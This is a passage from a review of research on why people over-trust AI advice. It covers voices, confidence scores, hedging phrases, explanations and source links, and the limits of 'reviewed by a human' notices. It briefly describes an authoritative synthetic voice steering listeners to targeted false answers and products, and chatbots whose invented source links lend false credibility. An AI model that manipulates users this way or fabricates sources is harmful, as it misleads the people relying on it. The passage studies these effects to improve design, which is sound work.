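People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the chatbot as more human-like, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The voice did not affect how trustworthy they found the system overall or whether they planned to check its answers elsewhere. The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the voice made errors harder to notice.

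The word "I" had no overall effect on ratings of accuracy. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. This difference has no obvious explanation and needs to be replicated. If it holds, "I" makes people more likely to believe answers about medications, where a mistake could do the most harm.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) found that the voice raised accuracy ratings by a similar amount in all four generations compared. It reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation. *Interface Matters* (2025) collected new data and found that trust in health information from the same LLM differed between text, speech and an embodied interface, but it had only 20 participants.

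The style of a voice may matter more than whether an interface uses one at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, played synthetic Mandarin speech to 36 young adults and tried to steer them towards a particular option. When the voice changed from neutral to authoritative, the share who chose a targeted false answer rose from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, the share who chose a targeted product rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. In a separate check of the recordings, listeners could barely tell normal from exaggerated versions of a style, so users may not notice how strongly a voice is being used to steer them.

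These large effects came from very few people and need to be replicated, especially in other languages. The targeted option may also have stood out because it sounded different from a normal assistant. Giving every option the same authoritative voice would show whether authority or contrast caused the effect. Until then, an interface that reads out several options should use one voice for all of them.

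Warm wording may have a similar effect to a human-like voice. Warmth and apparent understanding of the user's perspective don't make an answer more likely to be right, but *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that both predicted trust, and even how useful people found the system, across more than 2,000 conversations with LLMs.

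Recent research on persuasion does little to show how the effects of speech and text differ. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants that included spoken conversations about feminism between GPT-4o and people in Britain. People's opinions moved towards whichever stance the researchers had assigned to the model. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, but this was not associated with changes of opinion. The experiment had no text version for comparison, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested only text.

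None of these experiments compared how often people follow wrong advice when they hear it and when they read it. Testers could measure this with the methods they already use for written advice. A designer who wants the convenience of speech can keep the full answer on screen so that users can scan and recheck it. This may not cancel the effect of the voice, because Cohn's participants rated the spoken answers as more accurate even with the text in front of them.

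## Telling users how reliable the advice is

A human-sounding voice can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. Designers can correct such impressions by showing users how reliable the advice is, but they have three figures to choose from. Suppose a doctor uses an AI to check 1,000 photographs of moles for skin cancer. Working alone, she classifies 80% of them correctly, whatever the lighting. The AI correctly classifies 95% of the 800 photos taken in good light and 70% of the 200 taken in poor light.

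- Overall accuracy is the share of all the AI's answers that are right, which here is 90%. It helps the doctor decide whether to use the AI at all. If she followed every answer, she would get 900 photos right instead of 800. But the figure gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another.
- Accuracy on cases like this one is the share of right answers within a group that the user can recognise. If the doctor knows the figures for good and poor light, she can follow the AI on the first group and trust herself on the second. She would then get 920 photos right.
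- Confidence in this answer is a score for a single photo, such as 72%. It could help her find doubtful answers within each group, provided that answers with low scores really are wrong more often.

Testers can measure the first two by comparing the AI's past answers with the true diagnoses. To check confidence scores, they have to collect many answers with similar scores and count how many were right, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether its score was accurate.

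### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If an AI is perfectly calibrated, 90 of every 100 answers marked "90%" are right, and so are 60 of every 100 marked "60%". A common measure sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average score and share right)

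Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained an AI to recognise skin cancer and measured the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, where 0 means no mismatch. The error was 0.11, and it fell to 0.06 after they applied a correction that learns from other cases how often the AI is right at each raw score. Neither value is precise, because they measured both on 50 images sorted into ten groups, or about five images per group.

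Poor calibration can leave a user worse off than having no AI would. Suppose the mole checker marks every answer "90%". The doctor knows she is right 80% of the time, so she defers to it. On photos taken in poor light, the AI is right only 70% of the time, so her accuracy on those photos falls from 80% to 70%.

A confidence score that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high. If a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, she would keep her own answers over AI answers marked "70%". If those AI answers were actually right 90% of the time, her accuracy would be ten percentage points lower than if she had followed them.

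The mole checker's scores are perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 photos, since 900 of the answers are right. But a calibration figure from one mix of cases may not hold for a clinic with a different mix, or for the photos that one doctor finds hardest. Even a well-calibrated score can't help anyone find the wrong answers if it is the same for every photo.

Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, the doctor needs to compare it with her own accuracy on the same kind of photo to decide when to defer. A clinic could measure her accuracy using cases where the correct diagnosis is already known.

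### Why users cannot work it out for themselves

Users can't easily learn from experience how often answers marked "90%" are right, partly because of chance. An AI whose answers are right 70% of the time will still get nine or ten out of ten right about 15% of the time. To reduce the risk of confusing such an AI with a well-calibrated one to around 5%, a user would need to see about 50 answers marked "90%" and learn the outcome of each. Many users learn outcomes late or not at all.

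*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians still didn't learn when feedback was immediate. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

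The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
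|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (drug works) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 (drug works) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (drug does nothing) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 (drug does nothing) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's labels at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between neutral (3) and somewhat reliable (4), even though the labels had no value. The researchers asked only once, so nobody knows whether the physicians had trusted the labels more at the start. Physicians who rated the labels as more reliable did not follow them more closely.

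The physicians' own choices helped to hide the mistake. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that in the first experiment about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 others. The difference arose only because physicians had treated more of the first group, but it would look like confirmation to anyone who remembered how many recovered in each group. In the second experiment, the two groups had equal numbers of recoveries, but a physician would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second. To detect the error, physicians had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients within each group, and in the first experiment they left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

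The physicians' ratings for the "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. The physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered and ignored how many would have recovered anyway, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

Real physicians know much more about their patients than a label, and the participants weren't told how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it. Vinas and colleagues think the participants probably assumed someone had. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they don't show that people trust an AI's labels in particular. But they give designers a good reason to calculate the four recovery rates for users. A system that records labels, treatments and outcomes can display these rates, which a busy physician would struggle to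 keep in mind.

Miscalibrated scores are hard to notice too. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people worked with an AI to recognise cities from photographs, then judged whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of those with an underconfident AI and 26% of those with an overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the scores were about right. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians volunteered that the AI had become less reliable.

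### Percentages and frequencies

Li and colleagues also measured how wrong confidence scores affected people's answers. Their first experiment had 126 participants in three equal groups. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average stated confidence differed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence score, then answered again.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
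|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points above or below its actual accuracy, participants lost roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Misuse, which the paper measures as adopting wrong advice, rose from 28% with matching scores to 41% with overconfident ones.

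In a second experiment, intended to reduce this harm, another 126 people learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, received feedback after each practice question, and saw the AI's overall results. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. They could have adjusted for it by subtracting ten points from an overconfident score, but instead they trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. They misused the overconfident AI less but rejected more of its right answers, and Li and colleagues found no significant improvement in the outcome. Designers should therefore correct the scores themselves rather than warn users that the scores are wrong and leave them to make the correction.

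Correct scores may still have little effect if users don't know what to do with a percentage. Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person judged 15 images and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 12 images. One group saw no confidence figure, and the others saw the raw score, the corrected score, or the corrected score as a frequency. Participants who saw the frequency version read, for example, that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign.

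| Format | Switched more often when AI confidence was higher | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | No | 8 of 18 cases |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 cases |
| Corrected percentage | No | 14 of 23 cases |
| Corrected frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 cases |

Only people who saw frequencies adjusted their behaviour to the AI's confidence. None of the formats reduced switching to wrong advice, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. People were right on 53% of images before seeing the advice and 67% afterwards. The AI was right on 80%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

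A better format did not prevent errors, and one image helps explain why. The AI called a melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had first recognised it as cancer. No format can help when a wrong answer has a high score, because a person who understands the score perfectly has more reason to give up a right answer.

The evidence for frequencies is promising but limited. Only about a dozen people used each format. Besides turning a percentage into a count, the frequency version gave two numbers, and a hurried reader might have remembered "51 in 100" and become more cautious than the score justified. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which frequencies helped people match their trust to the AI's confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate.

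### Using confidence without gaining from it

People can respond sensibly to confidence information and still gain nothing overall. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students managed uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, on 200 simulated missions. For each mission, a recommender that was right 75% of the time proposed one of two vehicles. About half the students also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

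When the label showed that the recommender was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more wrong advice than when it showed high confidence, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and found the work harder. Averaged over all missions, they were no more accurate than the students without labels. In signal detection terms, the labels mainly shifted their decision criterion, or how readily they accepted advice.

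Part of the reason may be that the possible gain is small. Suppose that "highly confident" advice is right 85% of the time, "somewhat confident" advice is right 65% of the time, and each label covers half of the missions. An operator who is right 60% of the time alone should follow all of the advice, so the labels can't improve her decisions and may lead her to reject good advice. An operator who is right 70% of the time should ignore the less confident advice, but doing so perfectly would gain her only 2.5 percentage points over following all of it. Confidence information helps when it identifies many cases in which the user is clearly better than the AI.

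*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a system's confidence in its current advice about ice on the aircraft, and gave others only its overall reliability. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias, but many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, which was sometimes right. Low confidence is a reason to check the evidence directly, not to do the opposite of what the system recommends.

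Changing the format of the number may not help much either. The same paper cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid.

Clinicians seem to respond to confidence scores in a similar way. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 clinicians reading breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. High scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses, while low scores reduced agreement with the AI and slowed the clinicians down. The low scores may not have caused the slowdown, since those images may have been harder to read.

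### Putting doubt into words

Chatbots usually express confidence through wording, and spoken assistants have few other ways to do it. But the wording is often a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. Sánchez describes a plausible concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an LLM's output deserves, but notes that none of the reviewed studies tested this directly.

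Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measured the model's internal confidence by the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants read the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

When participants read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' internal scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, so they had little except the wording to judge the answers by.

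The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence, each at three lengths. When the wording matched the internal score, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that wording can give people useful information. But Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured what people believed about the answers, and the drone operators' experience suggests that more accurate beliefs do not guarantee better decisions.

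Words also convey reliability only coarsely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when only the phrase around it changed.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

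All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The larger gaps are less likely to be, since nearly every phrase with "not sure" or "maybe" scored 8% or less, and most of the confident ones scored 80% or more. A designer who wants to convey a 60% chance has few phrases that people will read that way. If the interface says "I'm not sure", people will probably discard an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

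People relied on answers that began "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although the phrase contains no claim of certainty. Leaving out any mention of confidence therefore still influences users, because they guess at it themselves.

Expressing doubt in the first person may also make a difference. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, found that first-person expressions of doubt made people agree with an LLM less often and give more accurate answers themselves, mainly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal expressions had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. First-person wording also makes a chatbot sound more like a person, which might raise trust in answers that contain no such phrase. Designers who use it to reduce over-reliance should check for this effect.

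Hedging helps only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. An LLM that writes "I'm not sure" regardless of how likely its answer is to be right would discourage users from relying on right and wrong answers alike. A safer design would use a fixed rule to choose the phrase from a confidence score that testers have calibrated, and show the score beside it. Steyvers and colleagues note that the confidence a model states has proved less accurate than confidence derived from its internal probabilities, so a product that can only use stated confidence needs more calibration.

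### Accuracy figures and traffic lights together

The most encouraging result comes from the second trial by the research group in Pakistan, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. The trial was set up much like the first, but 72 physicians took part, the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone received planted errors in three of the six cases.

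Half of the trial tested a nudge with two parts. When a physician opened the recommendation, the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Below it, each recommendation carried a confidence figure and a coloured light, which the researchers derived from the average of three LLMs from different families. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, gives the rules for the colours:

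- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The score depended mostly on the leading diagnosis but also on the evidence for and against it and the next steps, so the gain doesn't mean 7.6% more correct diagnoses. In the group's first trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The nudge may recover a good part of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons.

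The trial can't show which part of the nudge helped, because one group saw both ChatGPT's test accuracy and the coloured light, and the other saw neither. The two parts may even have worked against each other. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing any accuracy figure made people rely on an AI more, even when the figure was 50% on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance. If ChatGPT's test accuracy had the same effect on physicians, the light would have had to counteract it, and would work better alone. The accuracy figure could equally have made physicians who had expected perfection more cautious, while the light added nothing.

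A study could separate the effects of the two parts by comparing four groups: one that sees neither, one that sees only the accuracy figure, one that sees only the light and its confidence figure, and one that sees both. A fifth group could see the confidence figure without the colour. Researchers should also report results separately for cases with and without planted errors.

The lights may also have been more accurate in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other LLMs may easily detect mistakes that no LLM made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models with similar training may make the same one and produce a reassuring light. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT made itself.

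The accuracy figure came from standard medical datasets, so it measures overall accuracy on those questions and may be too high or too low for the patients in one clinic. The figure also sets the boundary between red and orange, so an unsuitable benchmark would distort both parts of the nudge.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The same notice would be true of an AI that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in ten thousand. It doesn't include the AI's accuracy on similar cases or a score for the answer on the screen, so it wouldn't help the doctor with the mole photographs decide when to trust her own judgment over the AI's.

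A reliability notice that is the same beside right and wrong answers can help users tell them apart only if it prompts them to check. Users who read it but don't check can only become more suspicious of all answers, including the right ones. Users who see it on every screen may well stop reading it, as clinicians do with alerts that are usually irrelevant.

The closest evidence on behaviour is discouraging. Reminders to check did not reduce errors among Skitka's students. Li and colleagues gave a much more specific warning, that the AI's scores were too high or too low, but this did not improve people's results either. By contrast, red marks on particular doubtful figures led Spatharioti's SUV buyers to ask again when they needed to. None of these experiments tested the wording that chatbots use, and a notice might help more with people who have never used an AI and assume it is always right.

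Vinas and colleagues suggest a stronger notice, a label marking the AI as experimental. They think physicians would have given the patients' outcomes more weight if they had seen one. That is plausible, because the label would contradict an assumption the physicians probably held, but the experiments did not include one. Qazi and colleagues kept a general warning on screen, even beside a green light, to discourage complacency. Their trial did not compare screens with and without the warning, so it does not show whether the warning affected the result.

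A fair test would randomly assign users to see no notice, the usual general notice or a specific one, such as "About 3 in 10 answers about photos taken in poor light are wrong". Testers would plant errors in answers about both poorly lit and well-lit photos, then record how often users checked answers, followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. If the specific notice works, users who see it should check more answers about poorly lit photos than the other groups do, and about as many answers about well-lit ones. Product teams should not count the general notice as a safeguard until they have tested it this way in their own product.

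## Giving explanations and sources that users can check

A notice that prompts users to check an answer achieves little if checking means doing the whole task again. Explanations are supposed to make checking easier. If an AI tells a doctor that a mole is harmless because its border is regular, she can look at the border and has reason to reject the answer if it is ragged. Designers hope that wrong answers will come with bad explanations and that users will notice.

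Early experiments seemed to bear this out, since people decided more accurately when the AI gave explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in eight of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people correctly told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their results, whether or not they understand the explanations.

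### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Their online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights on the words that most influenced its answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for logic questions).

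On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out.

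The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Working alone, most people could correctly classify the reviews that the AI got wrong, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people stopped deferring to the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes, but did not test this.

The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice alongside its first, either every time or only when its confidence was low. The low-confidence version made people agree with doubtful answers less often but did not make them significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. Explanations written by a person did no better, although on the beer reviews 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only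 a confidence score.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied that these explanations had saved people too little work. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Judging whether an argument about a logic question is sound takes about as much thought as answering the question, so many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. They expected an explanation to reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than solving the task.

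They tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested one exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route had no detectable effect on over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

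In a second experiment, people saw the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The drawing and the list contained the same information and differed only in how much effort they took to use. This is close to the test that Skitka's simulator experiments lacked, and is the best evidence so far that automation bias comes partly from people saving effort.

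People also over-relied on the AI less when the researchers paid them 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. If the AI errs on one maze in five, a perfect check adds an average of ten cents to a participant's pay at the higher rate. At the lower rate it adds a fifth of a cent, which is little reward for tracing a 50-by-50 maze.

In the most striking version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and a real product could rarely copy it, because software that can detect where its own route breaks a rule could find another route instead.

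Checking a route drawn through a maze is quick, and it also settles whether the route works, because the route either crosses a wall or doesn't. Checking most advice is less conclusive. For example, a wrong diagnosis can come with an explanation in which every sentence is true. A doctor can confirm that a mole's border is regular, as the explanation says, even if the mole is a melanoma.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI to summarise a 40-page lease that she hasn't read, and the summary says she can leave after two years. If the only explanation is that "the lease contains a break clause", she would have to read the lease to check it. If the summary quotes the clause and gives its page number, she can check it in a minute. But she still can't quickly check whether the summary left anything out. A later clause might cancel the right to leave if she has ever paid late, and she would have to read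 the whole lease to find it.

An interface can make an AI's answer harder to accept by leaving out the verdict, so that people have to work through the reasoning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar before and after seeing advice from an LLM. When the advice only guided them towards an answer, people became better at keeping their own right answers, but they took significantly longer. A disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. In general, the versions they tested reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad.

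### More reasons to agree

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how an interface can reveal more of the AI's reasoning without making its answers easier to check. Its 240 participants, who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict based on the photographs and specifications together. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, and some saw written explanations. The table gives the results for the four groups, with the last two columns rounded.

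| Interface | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The fullest interface scored highest on appropriate reliance, which the paper measures by the first column, but people who used it agreed with the AI more and caught no more of its errors. Overriding of wrong advice fell across the four groups, though the drop could be due to chance. Agreeing more helped because the AI was right on 75% of the cars. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest interface would have led to worse decisions than the plain verdict. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than the average in any group.

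When the two separate verdicts on a car matched, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80% and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 38% to 25%. Showing the verdicts had almost no effect when they conflicted.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts matched. Participants had no way to know this, and two independent appraisers who agree are usually more likely to be right. But both verdicts came from the same language model, which may make the same mistake about a car whether it is given the photographs or the specifications. A designer who displays several outputs from one model as if they were independent opinions may give users unwarranted confidence.

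These results fit the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's advice easier to check. The AI might explain that a car's low mileage justifies its price. The buyer can check the mileage herself, but to judge whether the price is fair, she needs to know what similar cars sell for. Seeing three recent sales of the same model would probably have helped her more than any explanation of the AI's verdict, although no group in the experiment was shown such sales.

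### Explanations, contradictions and sources in chatbot answers

LLMs usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean these supporting details. These details give reasons to believe the answer but may not describe how the model reached it, so users who find them convincing learn little about the model. Many of the 16 people in the paper's preliminary study took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a roughly faithful account of how it works.

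In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of prepared LLM answers, half of which were wrong. Each LLM answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the LLM's.

| The answer came with | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
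| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People followed wrong answers more than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answer often sounded more plausible.)

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as in Bansal's experiments. Sources alone made people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, which is what designers want. But sources alone may not be the best choice for an accurate chatbot. By a rough calculation from these figures, adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more right decisions overall if the LLM was right more than about 57% of the time, but users would catch fewer of its errors.

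Some of the wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers could check this with simple mental arithmetic and no outside knowledge. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

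That gives some support to the idea that people check AI advice more when checking takes less effort, but an easy check was clearly not enough for most people, who may never have noticed that there was anything to check. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would catch only some errors, and wrong answers will contain fewer contradictions as models become more consistent.

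### Links that few people open

A source link lets a user compare an answer with evidence that the LLM did not write, but only if she opens it. In Kim's experiment, people opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they had the option. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time. People opened sources slightly less often when the answer included an explanation. The explanation may have discouraged some of them, but the difference could be due to chance.

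Opening a source went with better decisions, especially when the LLM was wrong.

| | Right when the LLM was right | Right when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 73% | 20% |
| Sources available, none opened | 75% | 24% |
| At least one source opened | 82% | 37% |

The people who opened sources may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. They also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. They still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the LLM was wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A reader who opens a link to a long page still has to find the relevant passage, such as a sentence about echidnas on a page about mammals.

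A link affects users even if they don't open it, because it makes the answer look researched. When the LLM was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible. A fabricated link would look the same as a real one to anyone who didn't click it, so a chatbot that invents sources could gain credibility from them while giving users nothing to check.

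How often people open source links depends heavily on the setting. In Kim's preliminary study, people thought aloud while researchers watched, and they checked sources 64% of the time. Participants in the main experiment earned a flat fee whether or not they were right, so a patient looking up her own medicine may be more diligent than they were. A product team needs to measure the rate in its own product, separately for right and wrong answers. If users open links equally often for both, they are probably not spotting the doubtful answers on their own.

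### Bringing the evidence to the user

Putting the evidence in the same window as the answer makes checking easier. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, where 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain.

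Participants used the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This is worrying because the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict also depended more on the AI's own account of it. However, these findings rest partly on what people reported using, and evidence that people find useful does not always lead to a better decision.

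Easy access to evidence can also make the AI's advice unnecessary. In Warren's pilot sessions, people with unlimited time often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the task and set a five-minute limit to make people engage with the AI. A designer whose users do the same may have built a good search tool and could reasonably drop the verdict.

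Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names so that familiar publishers would not sway participants, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. A product should show the names, because a quotation from a medicines regulator deserves more weight than one from a shop selling the drug.

Neither Kim's experiment nor Warren's varied how hard the evidence was to reach. Testers could give three groups the same answers, with a link to the top of the source page for one group, a link to the relevant passage for another, and the passage itself beside the claim for the third. Planted errors should include claims that the passage contradicts and claims that it supports only out of context, as with the lease in which a later clause cancels the break clause. If the effort of checking is what matters, people should catch more of the contradicted claims as the passage gets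 easier to reach. They may catch fewer of the claims supported only out of context, because a quotation that seems to confirm the claim gives them little reason to open the document.

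## Saying what a human has checked

A quotation beside a claim helps only users who have the time and knowledge to judge it. Many interfaces therefore offer human validation, in which a person checks the AI's output, and add a notice such as "reviewed by a human". In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". How much this should reassure a reader depends on what the person checked and whether they had already seen the AI's answer.

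### Four meanings of "reviewed by a human"

The line "reviewed by a human" on a patient's AI-written scan summary could refer to any of four checks.

| What somebody did | What the patient may infer | A clearer notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the system once | How often it was right on the test cases, if her scan resembles them and the system has not changed since | "We tested this system on 1,000 scans in March. Nobody has checked your summary." |
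| Checked a sample of summaries | Roughly how often recent summaries are wrong | "A radiologist checks one summary in 50. She did not check yours." |
| Checked this summary after seeing the AI's answer | A person had the chance to object and did not | "A radiologist read this summary and then looked at your scan." |
| Checked the scan independently | Two separate readings gave the same result | "A radiologist read your scan before seeing the AI's result, and agreed with it." |

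A sample with no mistakes gives less assurance than it may seem to. If a radiologist checks 100 random summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain no mistakes.

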